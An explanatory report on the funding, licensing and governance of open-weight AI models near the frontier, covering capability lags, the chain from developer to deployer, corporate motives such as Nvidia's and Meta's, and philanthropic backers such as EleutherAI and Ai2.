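# Who funds and governs openly released AI models near the frontier: money, use restrictions and accountability

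## What an open-weight release is and who takes part in it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, so that anyone can download and run it. A language model turns text into numbers, puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for each word, or part of a word, that might come next. The weights, also called parameters, are the fixed numbers in that calculation. Training adjusts them repeatedly to improve the predictions, and when training stops they hold whatever the model has learned. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* gives a file size of several hundred gigabytes for the weights of a model as large as Meta's Llama 4.

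With closed models such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, and customers reach the model through an app or an API, an interface through which one program calls another. The developer can refuse a request, correct the model overnight or switch it off. It has no such control over a downloaded copy of an open-weight model. Whoever has the file can run it on machines that never contact the developer, keep it for good, copy it, modify it and build it into a product. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, costs a small fraction of what the original training did. AI Central estimates that it takes a few hours on a single high-end processor with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*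 notes that an organisation running its own model also takes over the security, software updates and legal compliance that a vendor would otherwise handle.

Developers who release a model's weights usually withhold its training data and code. A fully open model comes with its training data, code and documentation as well as its weights, so outsiders can check why it behaves as it does or retrain it. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, classes OLMo, which he helped build at the research institute Ai2, and EleutherAI's Pythia as fully open. Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM are open-weight only. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall somewhere between, since Nvidia releases much of the data but not all.

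Almost no model near the frontier is fully open. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases up to September 2026. None of them supplied the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), James Landay, who directs the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, calls the practice "open distribution". The vocabulary remains in dispute. The British industry body OpenUK judged in July 2026 that the Initiative's definition had failed to win support and that people had switched to the term "open weight", though journalists and companies still write "open source" about models whose training data nobody outside the developer has seen.

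### How near is near-frontier

At the start of December 2026, the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days it was behind the best closed models. He takes an open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a composite of many tests, and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December, Kimi scored 337 and the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's score 93 days before. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November.

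Most other measures give a longer lag. In May, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January 2026, and compared the difference in capability to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the US frontier.

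Some of this disagreement probably comes from the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on private ones, as one would expect if developers had tuned their models to the public questions. In early November, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its other composite, the Intelligence Index, so that laboratories could not train on most of it. Later that month, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported scores on that index of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. This wide margin also suggests tuning, but it does not have a single cause, because the new version added tests on which Chinese models do worse, such as one for made-up answers.

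Computer security matters most for misuse, and estimates of how far open models lag vary less there. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Epoch AI puts GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index in October, six to seven months behind. A model's general strength is a poor guide to its cyber capabilities. Kimi K3, Moonshot's flagship of July, performed significantly below the newest cyber-capable models in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The chairmen of two US House committees were more alarmed in November, writing in a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese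 Communist Party that nobody could still assume a safe six-month lead in this field. But their example, a Zhipu model that matched an American system from five months earlier, is close to Epoch AI's estimate.

"Near-frontier", then, means roughly three to eight months behind the best publicly released closed models, and further behind the models that laboratories have not released. The range may widen, as Tom's Hardware reports estimates of up to nine months for Chinese models now that the United States is cutting off access to rented chips and American laboratories are blocking distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

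### From funder to user

Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, went from release to resale in about two months, and the process involved most of the kinds of parties that take part in an open-weight release. Alibaba and the venture firm HongShan back Moonshot, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). A funder decides whether to pay, how much, and on what conditions. The developer, Moonshot, decides what data to train on, which dangers to test for, whether to publish the weights at all, and under what licence.

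Moonshot released K2.5 in January 2026. Developers mostly share their weights through Hugging Face, a platform that decides which files to host and can take pages down, but cannot remove copies already made. It holds over two million models, but about 200 of them account for nearly half of all downloads, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026). Many products therefore start from the choices of a few developers.

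Other hosts run the model as well as storing it. Few people who download a model of this class could run it themselves. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for serving it requires 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI. Many businesses rent access instead. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) describes one such arrangement, in which the American company Fireworks AI offers Kimi K3 to customers of Microsoft's cloud. In practice, a good part of "open" use still depends on companies like this, which choose their models and customers and can cut a customer off.

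Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, is a downstream developer in this chain. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company compared candidate base models on running speed and on its own tests of coding knowledge, and chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters. Cursor then trained the model further on a large body of code, followed by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score) on simulated programming sessions. By Cursor's account, the base contributed about a quarter of the computing used for the final product. A downstream developer decides both what to make of the model and whether to disclose its origin. Cursor launched Composer 2 in March without mentioning Kimi. Within hours, a developer spotted a Kimi identifier in data returned by Cursor's service, according to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*; The Decoder's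 *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot's staff with the discovery. Moonshot, which had a commercial arrangement with Cursor through Fireworks, did not object. One of Cursor's founders conceded that leaving Kimi out had been "a miss".

The deploying business and the user come next. A software firm that buys Cursor for its staff decides which code the model may access and who checks the results, while the programmer decides what to ask for and what to accept. Airbnb, another deploying business, runs customised versions of Qwen for customer support. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports, citing the House investigation, that one of these assistants handles roughly 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. A guest arguing about a refund has little reason to suspect that Alibaba trained the model. The committees also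 found that Airbnb had neither paid a Chinese developer nor kept a commercial agreement with one, so a model's developer and the business deploying it may have no dealings with each other.

One person or organisation can fill several of these roles. Cursor both modified the model and sold it to the public, and a hobbyist who downloads weights, retrains them and runs them at home fills every role after the developer's. The companies involved can also change owners. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, and by November Cursor had told the House committees that it would look into phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk", as Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports. The decision was Cursor's to make, because Moonshot could not have recalled K2.5.

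### Why people want open models, and what they cost

The most concrete benefit is privacy. A bank or a hospital that runs a model on its own machines sends nothing to an outside company. It also gains a model that nobody else can alter or withdraw. That advantage became practical in 2026, when a Commerce Department order forced Anthropic to take two of its models fully offline, according to Stanford HAI. Supporters also claim that open weights increase competition, and prices partly support this. The Decoder lists Composer 2 at 50 cents per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one), a tenth of the price of Claude Opus 4.6. Supporters have their own motives, though. Lambert lists among them companies that want AI models to be cheap because they sell something that goes with them. Nvidia, which sells the chips, signed an open letter in the summer of 2026 against "premature restrictions"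 on open weights.

The benefit to research and outside scrutiny depends on how much the developer publishes. Anyone with the weights can probe, retrain and test a model without asking permission, which users of a closed service cannot do. But Landay argues that researchers cannot pursue whole lines of study, such as how training data shapes a model's cultural assumptions, without access to the data. By that argument, the scientific case for openness applies mainly to fully open models, which are scarce near the frontier.

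Open-weight models are cheap to download but expensive to train. Open models account for about 20 percent of usage by volume of text and 4 percent of revenue, according to Mozilla figures cited by the Open Source Initiative. Sales of access to the models seem unlikely to cover the cost of training, so someone with another reason to fund it has to make up the difference. The source of that money may affect how a developer governs the model, including what it tests for, forbids and declines to release. A cloud company, a state fund and a charitable foundation want different things in return, so they might attach different conditions.

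The main objection to open release is that nobody can undo it. The AI Security Institute describes "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", because users can strip out a model's safeguards, pass copies on and run them where no one is watching. The House committees said that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model would take a few thousand dollars of computing. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users, and the model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser at about $1,000 each. A company that found a customer doing this through its own service could close the account, but Zhipu cannot cut off someone who runs a downloaded copy.

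When a developer no longer controls its model, it can be hard to say who is responsible for the harm it causes. Suppose a flaw in K2.5 had survived Cursor's retraining and damaged a client's systems. Moonshot introduced the flaw, Fireworks supplied the licence, Cursor did three quarters of the training and sold the result, and the client chose to use the model on its code. Each had some chance to prevent the harm, and each could argue that another had a better chance. If the model was downloaded anonymously, the developer and the person who did the damage may be the only ones who could be held responsible.

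## Companies and investors that pay for open models

Most companies that give a model away expect to earn from something else. But in *What comes next with open models*, Lambert thinks that most firms that took up open models in 2025 acted out of hope, principle or generosity, and that very few had a real monetary reason. The biggest spenders do seem to have one. Nvidia wants to sell chips, Alibaba wants to sell cloud services, and Meta wants to weaken competitors that charge for what it gives away. A group of start-ups hopes that free users will become paying customers. Each motive influences who in the company decides on a release and what would make the company stop releasing models.

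### What it costs to train one

Developers who publish training costs count different things. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model underneath R1, gives a cost of $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million hours of chip time at an assumed $2 an hour. DeepSeek said this covered only the final training, not earlier research and trial runs. Meta reported about 31 million hours on similar chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, eleven times as many as DeepSeek reported for V3.

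Arcee AI, a San Francisco start-up with about 30 staff, put much of its remaining cash into a single model, Trinity Large, in late 2025. It had previously raised $50 million in total, at a valuation of $240 million. Mint reports that Arcee trained the model on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips and had a budget of roughly $20 million. Pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, took 33 days, or about 1.6 million chip-hours. The budget works out to more than $12 per chip-hour, so it probably covered more than this one run. Trinity Large is much smaller than the top models and trails those of Anthropic and OpenAI on many leading benchmarks. According to Nvidia, Arcee sells access to a reasoning version for about 90 cents per million output tokens.

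Costs nearer the frontier are much higher and still rising. Lambert writes in *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, that the price of training a relevant model is moving from millions of dollars to billions, and he argues that many companies should share the expense. Investors have funded at least one open-weight start-up on that scale, Reflection AI, which raised more than $2 billion before it had released its first open model. That is a hundred times what Arcee budgeted for Trinity Large.

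### Nvidia and the sale of chips

A few very large customers buy much of what Nvidia makes. Four direct customers accounted for 61 percent of its revenue in the quarter to October 2025, according to Nvidia's quarterly filing with the US securities regulator, although some of them may be manufacturers that build servers for others. The largest AI companies can afford to design their own chips, and Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, sees Nvidia's support for open models as a defence against losing their business. If thousands of businesses train, adapt and run models themselves, Nvidia has thousands of buyers and depends less on any one of them.

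Economists call two products complements when people use them together, like printers and ink. When one becomes cheaper, people buy more of the other, so the company selling the other gains. AI models are a complement to Nvidia's hardware, which would explain why Nvidia releases the training code for its Nemotron models and all the data it legally can, so that other firms can repeat the training as well as download the result. In Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens*, Lambert describes the aim as a world in which countless companies produce their own models on Nvidia's hardware. But Nvidia told its shareholders in *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for the year to January 2026, that open-source AI could reduce demand for its products if people deployed it on competitors' platforms.

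Nvidia's spending on open models is hard to establish. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* reported that the company would invest $26 billion in them over five years, citing a financial filing and interviews that executives gave to WIRED. The figure seems to come from Nvidia's report for the quarter to October 2025, which gives $26 billion as the total of the company's multi-year agreements to rent computing from cloud providers. Nvidia was to pay $1 billion in the last quarter of that fiscal year, $6 billion in each of the next two years, then $5 billion, $4 billion, and a final $4 billion from fiscal 2031 onwards. It expected to use the capacity for research and development and for DGX Cloud, a computing service that it sells, and the passage does not mention open models. The commitment shrinks if the cloud providers cut the capacity or sell it to someone else.

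The connection with open models therefore depends on what the executives told WIRED, and they may well have described the plan correctly. But the $26 billion was a rental bill on one date, and it has since changed. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2'26–FY'27 earnings* gives $29 billion for the quarter to July 2026. By October the cloud agreements and data-centre leases together came to $102 billion, up from $74 billion three months earlier, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026). Nvidia uses that capacity to design and test chips, write software for self-driving cars and develop AI models. It said on its November earnings call that it expected a growing share of the capacity to support the training of open models, according to Mint's *Nvidia launches Nemotron 4 as Jensen Huang returns as CEO*. That share could be worth a few billion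 dollars or several tens of billions. Nvidia can afford either amount. Even the largest annual payment in the original schedule, $6 billion, is less than 3 percent of its fiscal 2026 revenue of $215.9 billion.

A chip seller such as Nvidia has a strong reason to release models and little reason to restrict them, because it gains when people run a model on its chips, almost regardless of what they use it for. Misuse harms Nvidia only if customers or governments react, which may be one reason its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbies in Washington against early restrictions.

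Lambert can imagine three reasons for Nvidia to stop releasing open models. Nemotron might compete too well with Nvidia's biggest customers. Those customers might build their own chips and take away the profits that pay for Nemotron. Or the models might become so good that Nvidia kept them for itself. The conflict with customers looks the most immediate, because Nvidia has a large financial stake in closed developers. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. It has also guaranteed leases at a data-centre complex in Ohio, where its exposure could reach $105 billion. OpenAI is to rent nearly all of the complex for 20 years. If Nemotron took enough business from OpenAI, it would weaken a tenant whose rent Nvidia has guaranteed.

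### Dependence on one backer

Nvidia also pays for open models that other companies build. In fiscal 2026 it put $17.5 billion into private companies and infrastructure funds, including model makers that buy its chips, so part of the money comes back as sales. Mint names Nvidia as a big investor in three open-weight developers: Reflection AI; Poolside, which released a new version of its Laguna models in July 2026; and Thinking Machines Lab, which released its first open-weight model, Inkling, the same month. That spring, Nvidia had also launched the Nemotron Coalition, in which several AI laboratories contribute to open models. Lambert sees the coalition as one wealthy company's attempt to start, with its own money, what he thinks a consortium will eventually have to do.

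Ordinary venture investors have mostly not funded open models. Some doubt that a company can earn much from a model that anyone may use for free, and others have a conflict of interest. Joe Floyd, an early investor in Arcee who helped it raise money, told the Wall Street Journal, in an article Mint also carries, that he repeatedly heard investors decline because a success would hurt their stakes in Anthropic or OpenAI. These two companies received more than 60 percent of all venture money committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*. An American start-up that wants to train a large open model therefore has few sources of money other than Nvidia.

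The danger of relying on one backer became plain in November 2026. Huang resigned on the 12th, after press reports about his personal conduct. Two days later Lambert predicted that the money Huang had been "flooding the zone" with would very likely dry up. He called open models one of Huang's more ambitious, founder-style bets, which a successor busy steadying the company might not continue. Mint's *Nvidia's 'selective' funding* reports that on the 17th the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that Nvidia was "rigorously evaluating future investments, commitments, and guarantees". The board's chair said the same day that the board did not intend to bring Huang back.

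Six days later it did. The Korea Times' *A handshake with Jensen* (2026) describes a campaign by technology executives and investors, including two fund managers whose firms hold billions of dollars in Nvidia stock. President Trump and Vice-President Vance also intervened, partly because they saw Huang as the protector of American open-weight models, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. Soon after his return, Nvidia announced its Nemotron 4 models, the first due in early 2027. Kari Briski, a vice-president, called open models "a long-term commitment".

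There is no sign that Nvidia cut its spending on open models during those eleven days. Kress was talking about investments and "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, and she announced no withdrawal. Nvidia's contracts for computing had grown in the latest quarter and would have stayed in force under a new chief executive. But those contracts do not oblige Nvidia to train open models, and the start-ups it backs have no contract for their next funding round. Lambert worried about losing this discretionary money and also political protection. Huang was willing to use his influence in Washington on behalf of open models, and Lambert could not name an obvious replacement.

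### Alibaba and the sale of cloud services

Alibaba, Qwen's developer, runs China's largest cloud business. In February 2025 it announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. It needs customers for those data centres, and developers who have built products on the free Qwen models need somewhere to run those products. Alibaba can offer them a service that already works with Qwen. By August 2025 developers had shared over 160,000 modified versions of Qwen, compared with 140,000 of Llama and 38,000 of Mistral, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025).

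Those users don't have to rent Alibaba's servers, though. The House committees found that Airbnb, for one, has paid Alibaba nothing. To deal with this problem, Alibaba gives away many of its models but keeps some of the strongest for sale. It offered Qwen3-Max, its flagship of September 2025, only through its own services. Each release is thus a large company's product decision, and Alibaba can change which models it gives away whenever it brings out a new one. If other hosts took most of the business that Qwen creates, Alibaba would have good reason to charge for weaker models too.

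Amazon, which also sells cloud computing and designs its own chips, released an open model called Ergo at the beginning of December 2026, a few months after closing its laboratory for artificial general intelligence. Lambert (2026), in *Amazon's Ergo Open Model, US-China Gap Check-In, Escalating Geopolitics*, recalls Amazon's chief executive telling investors that customers wanted a good open model and worried about long-term dependence on China. Ergo's revenue-sharing licence gives Amazon part of what businesses earn from the model. Florian Brand, Lambert's co-host, argued that Amazon's cloud business already earns so much that the extra income would hardly justify the legal trouble for Amazon and its customers.

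### Meta's change of course

Meta earns its money from advertising. When it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that openness cost Meta little because selling access to models was not its business. He also wanted Meta to "control our own destiny" after years of following Apple's rules on Apple's phones. Free models also help Meta by making it harder for anyone else to charge high prices. Lambert wrote in August 2026 that releasing the weights of Meta's flagship, Muse Spark 1.2, would severely slow revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI, which depend on selling access. In his account, Nvidia wants other firms to build their own models, whereas Meta floods the market with finished ones.

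By the summer of 2025 Meta was already backing away from open models. It had delayed Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, and Zuckerberg suggested that it might keep future "superintelligence" models closed because of "novel safety concerns". AI Frontiers, which opposed the change, wrote that Meta and OpenAI were both adopting an unspoken rule of opening models behind the frontier and closing those at the frontier. OpenAI had just released gpt-oss, its first open language model in five years, and had approved the release partly because the model was weaker than its closed ones.

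Meta then partly reversed itself. On 11 August 2026, The Information's *Why Nvidia Is Trying To Develop The World's Best Open-Source AI Models* reported that Meta would open-source Muse Spark 1.2, which could give customers an alternative to popular Chinese models. In October Meta launched Muse Spark Open, which Nvidia's *Open Source* page describes as a coding model with 816 billion parameters. Because Meta optimised it for programming, it may differ from the flagship model in Meta's own products.

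Safety alone does not explain this sequence very well, because the model Meta opened in 2026 was almost certainly more capable than the one it had held back in 2025. A defender of Meta could consistently reply that strong Chinese models were public by then, so one more added little risk. But commercial reasons fit at least as well. Lambert attributes Meta's shift away from Llama to the cost of keeping pace at the frontier, and expects other companies to follow for the same reason. Any company that spends billions on a model will be tempted to sell it, but less so if customers are choosing free Chinese models anyway. Giving the model away then becomes a way to compete with those models. Meta's internal deliberations are not public, so how much safety and commerce each mattered remains a guess.

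Zuckerberg, who controls a majority of the votes at Meta, decided on both changes of course, and neither the outside shareholders nor the developers who had built on Llama could have prevented them. A promise of openness covers only the models already released. Llama's users kept their copies, and Lambert notes that many companies still run processes built on Llama 3, years after its release. But users could not make Meta release a successor or fix faults found in the old model.

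### Start-ups that hope to sell something else

Mistral, Moonshot AI, Z.ai (Zhipu's trading name) and MiniMax have no advertising or chip business to pay for their models. Their free models serve as marketing. A developer who likes one may then pay for the company's hosted version, a subscription or help adapting the model. The French company Mistral sells largely to businesses and governments that want to run AI on their own premises. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, including €1.3 billion from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. Mistral has kept some models closed, including Mistral Medium 3.

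The Chinese companies have spent far more than they earned. In the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing in January 2026, Zhipu reported revenue of 312 million yuan and a loss of nearly 3 billion yuan for 2024. MiniMax, which listed a day later, had revenue of about $53 million in the first nine months of 2025 and also lost heavily. Moonshot reportedly raised $500 million at the end of 2025. Lambert thinks all three may struggle to pay the growing cost of training.

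In companies like these, the founders usually decide what to release, but with the next funding round in mind, because a strong open model attracts attention and therefore investors. The same pressure may shorten safety testing, since a company that holds a model back for two months could fall behind a competitor. Investors could in principle ask for more caution before they invest. They could also ask the company to stop releasing its best models openly, and a company that loses money every month would find it hard to refuse.

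DeepSeek had no outside investors through the release of R1 in January 2025. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also co-founded High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by computer, and DeepSeek built its early models with High-Flyer's profits and chips. Liang could therefore publish the weights without explaining to anyone how the company would earn the money back, and no outside shareholder could demand that he test a model longer or keep it closed. A bad run at the hedge fund, a change of mind by Liang or an order from the Chinese government could still have stopped DeepSeek.

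### Can investor-funded laboratories keep giving away their best models?

In his essay on the consortium, Lambert argues that most of these companies cannot keep releasing their strongest models. Doing so gives up a competitive advantage that is worth more each year as closed models earn more, while each new model costs more than the last. He expects more companies to release small models that others can adapt cheaply, and fewer to release models near the frontier. He thinks the Chinese start-ups will probably feel the pressure first.

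Much of the evidence supports his view. Alibaba and Mistral have each kept strong models for paying customers. Zhipu's losses before its listing were more than nine times its revenue. Brand recalls that developers adopted permissive licences after DeepSeek released R1, and sees them now returning to terms that require commercial users to pay. This return suggests that the companies are not comfortable giving their models away.

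Laboratories have kept releasing open models. Moonshot published the weights of its best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November. The next day Thinking Machines announced Inkling 2 Small, under what Lambert calls a really open licence. The company was reportedly close to raising money at a valuation of $40 billion, so some investors are evidently still willing to pay for openness. Lambert treats Databricks and 01.ai, which have dropped out of training, as anomalies, and says that training competitive models has stayed affordable for longer than many people expected.

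Amazon's arrival and Meta's return have made strong open models more plentiful, contrary to his forecast. This is weaker evidence against him than it seems, because both companies pay for the models out of profits from other businesses. They could even make it harder for the start-ups to earn money, since the start-ups now have to compete with free models from companies that do not need the revenue.

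Open models may also be able to make a profit. Chips are now so scarce that companies hosting open models can charge well above cost, and Lambert cites figures from DeepSeek that point to very large margins. Laboratories that host their own models also earn these margins. Lambert doubts that this will help them for long, because Anthropic and OpenAI have bought so much capacity that smaller firms struggle to get chips, and large closed companies run their models more efficiently. When chips become plentiful, competition between hosts should reduce margins, which would benefit users but make it harder for those who paid for training to recover their money.

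Money may also matter less than this argument assumes. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, says talent is scarcer than money. He points out that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all at times fallen behind Chinese laboratories that spent less. If he is right, a skilled team such as Moonshot's can stay near the frontier on a budget too small for others, and its investors can keep funding it for longer.

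Start-ups can give away their best models as long as investors cover the losses, and investors were still doing so in December 2026, so it is too strong to say that start-ups cannot. But no start-up has yet shown that an open near-frontier model earns enough to pay for its successor, as it would have to for the start-up to stop depending on those investors. Revenue-sharing licences are the most direct attempt to earn that money. Lambert called it a crucial question whether they bring in substantial revenue, and he was still hoping that the laboratories would tell him.

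## Philanthropic and public money for open models

Non-profit laboratories and publicly funded institutes build most fully open models. Unlike start-ups, they do not have to earn back what a model costs. But they still need donors or governments to pay for each new one, and very few have offered enough to train a model near the frontier.

### EleutherAI

EleutherAI, which made the Pythia models, began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao set up a server on the chat platform Discord for people who wanted to reproduce OpenAI's unreleased GPT-3. The volunteers wrote the code and assembled the data in their spare time, and companies lent the hardware. Google provided processors for GPT-Neo and GPT-J through a programme for researchers, and the cloud company CoreWeave provided them for GPT-NeoX-20B, which came out in early 2022. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation,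 and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a 2023 statement to a US Senate forum, EleutherAI's executive director Stella Biderman said that each of the three was the largest open-source language model when it came out.

The borrowed chips did not cover salaries, and in early 2023 EleutherAI said that most contributors could not keep up cutting-edge research on top of a 40-hour job, as The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* reports. It became a non-profit institute with about 20 full-time researchers. Its backers included Stability AI, which made image generators; Hugging Face; the design company Canva; Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub; and two companies that rent out chips, CoreWeave and Lambda. The US government also helped. Biderman told the senators that EleutherAI and two foreign research groups held the only major grant for advancing AI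 on the government's largest supercomputer.

Two years later the institute's annual budget was still under $3 million, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). By then its donors also included the foundations Open Philanthropy, funded largely by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and the Omidyar Network, set up by eBay's founder. EleutherAI had turned down an investor who offered to raise $100 million if it gave up its non-profit status. It had also stopped trying to build the largest open models, Biderman said, "because there are other people doing it" with far bigger budgets. EleutherAI now lists 15 full- and part-time staff, who work on openly licensed training text, tools for testing models, and safeguards that survive fine-tuning.

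When EleutherAI became an institute, the technology journalist Kyle Wiggers questioned whether a group with commercial backers such as Stability AI and Hugging Face was as independent as it claimed. There is no public evidence that a donor asked EleutherAI to stop training large models. It had a plausible reason of its own to stop, since researchers could by then get large models to study elsewhere. Its budget would have forced the same decision anyway, because the roughly $20 million that Arcee set aside for Trinity Large is more than six times EleutherAI's annual budget.

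### Ai2 and Paul Allen's fortune

Ai2, the developer of OLMo, spent $145 million in 2024, about fifty times EleutherAI's budget. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started the institute in Seattle in 2014 and funded it through his company Vulcan. His estate took over after he died in 2018. The tax filings in ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence* put Ai2's revenue at $53 million in 2021 and $206 million in 2024, with contributions making up at least 99 percent of it every year. The filings do not identify the donors, so the estate's exact share is not public. Federal awards covered only $1.86 million of Ai2's spending in 2024, according to ProcurementExpress' *Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence*. OLMo's cost is hard to determine because the same budget pays for software that searches scientific papers, tracks wildlife and spots illegal fishing.

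Ai2's main backer today is the Fund for Science and Technology, a private foundation that Allen's estate created on his instructions. His sister Jody Allen chairs the fund's board and also sits on Ai2's board, so the donor has a direct role in governing the developer. At its public launch in August 2025, the fund promised at least $500 million over four years for bioscience, the environment and "AI for good". Its *Focus Areas* page describes AI as a way to find scientific solutions that improve the health of the planet and its people. The page also says that the foundation funds Ai2, but it does not mention building general-purpose models.

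The fund has $3.1 billion, according to GeekWire. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5 percent of their assets each year, which for this fund would be around $155 million, barely more than Ai2 spent in 2024. If the fund paid out only that much and covered all of Ai2's spending, it would have almost nothing left for biology or the environment. It may soon have much more money. The estate agreed to sell the Portland Trail Blazers basketball team for a reported $4.25 billion and put the Seattle Seahawks, an American football team, on the market at an expected price of more than $9 billion. GeekWire expects the fund to oversee a large part of the proceeds. Whether it keeps funding large open models will therefore depend on its priorities as well as its resources.

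### The departures of 2026

On 12 March 2026 Ai2 told its staff of about 200 that Ali Farhadi, its chief executive since 2023, was leaving. Bill Hilf, the board chair, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to do research at the largest scale. Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to weigh whether keeping pace with technology companies was the best use of donated money.

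Later that month Microsoft hired Farhadi, the chief operating officer Sophie Lebrecht, and two research leaders: Hanna Hajishirzi, who had co-led OLMo, and Ranjay Krishna, who had led Molmo, a family of models that handle images and text. GeekWire reported that by May at least ten people had left for Microsoft, including the core of the OLMo team. Ai2 called this "a small number of departures", which was fair as a share of its staff, but it had lost much of the group that knew how to build its main language model.

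GeekWire, citing unnamed people with knowledge of the situation, linked the departures to a change in how the fund financed Ai2. The fund had previously given Ai2 an overall annual budget but was now moving to require proposals. These people expected it to favor practical applications over open foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build. A spokesperson for the fund responded that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its strategy, but did not address how it would distribute the money. In later articles, GeekWire treated the new process and its role in the departures as settled, but did not add a named source.

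Hilf's view of the cost is on the record, and so is the fund's general preference for using AI on problems in science and the environment. The claim that the fund's new process drove researchers away relies on unnamed people and on timing. The timing fits, since Hilf said he and Farhadi had been discussing the change for about six months, which means the talks began around September 2025, just after the fund's launch. But Microsoft could offer these researchers far more computing power than Ai2 could, and they might have left for that reason alone. Ai2 had also begun to turn towards applied work before the fund's launch. Ted Schmitt, a senior director at Ai2, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in early 2025 that the institute no longer needed to do some things because companies would do them.

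A funding cut would not explain much of what Ai2 did in 2026 either, because Hilf said that all the programmes planned for that year were fully funded. Proposals would probably matter more from 2027. By then the fund will have had new leadership for some time, since Lynda Stuart, its first chief executive, left in May 2026. The fund remained interested in applied work after she left. In September it backed a nearly $95 million project to design biological molecules with AI, according to Axios' *Seattle science powerhouses bet big on AI-designed biology* (2026). About half of that money goes to the Allen Institute, a separate organisation that studies biology.

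Ai2 has kept publishing models since the departures. Ai2's *Newsletter archive* lists MolmoWeb, an agent that uses websites, in April; MolmoAct 2, a model for robots, in June; and MolmoMotion, which predicts how objects will move, in July. Ai2 released OLMo-core 3 in October. It is software for training large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each word. On 30 November Ai2 released Olmicro, a set of five language models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. It also published checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved at many points during training, so that researchers can see when an ability first appears. A day later, Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* announced a research agent with 4 billion parameters.

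None of these is a larger successor to OLMo 3, the flagship that Ai2 released in November 2025. Olmicro is a good model for studying how language models learn, and its small size helps with that. OLMo-core 3 suggests that Ai2 has not given up on large models. A year without a new flagship is weak evidence that Ai2 has changed direction, especially because the people who would have built one had just left.

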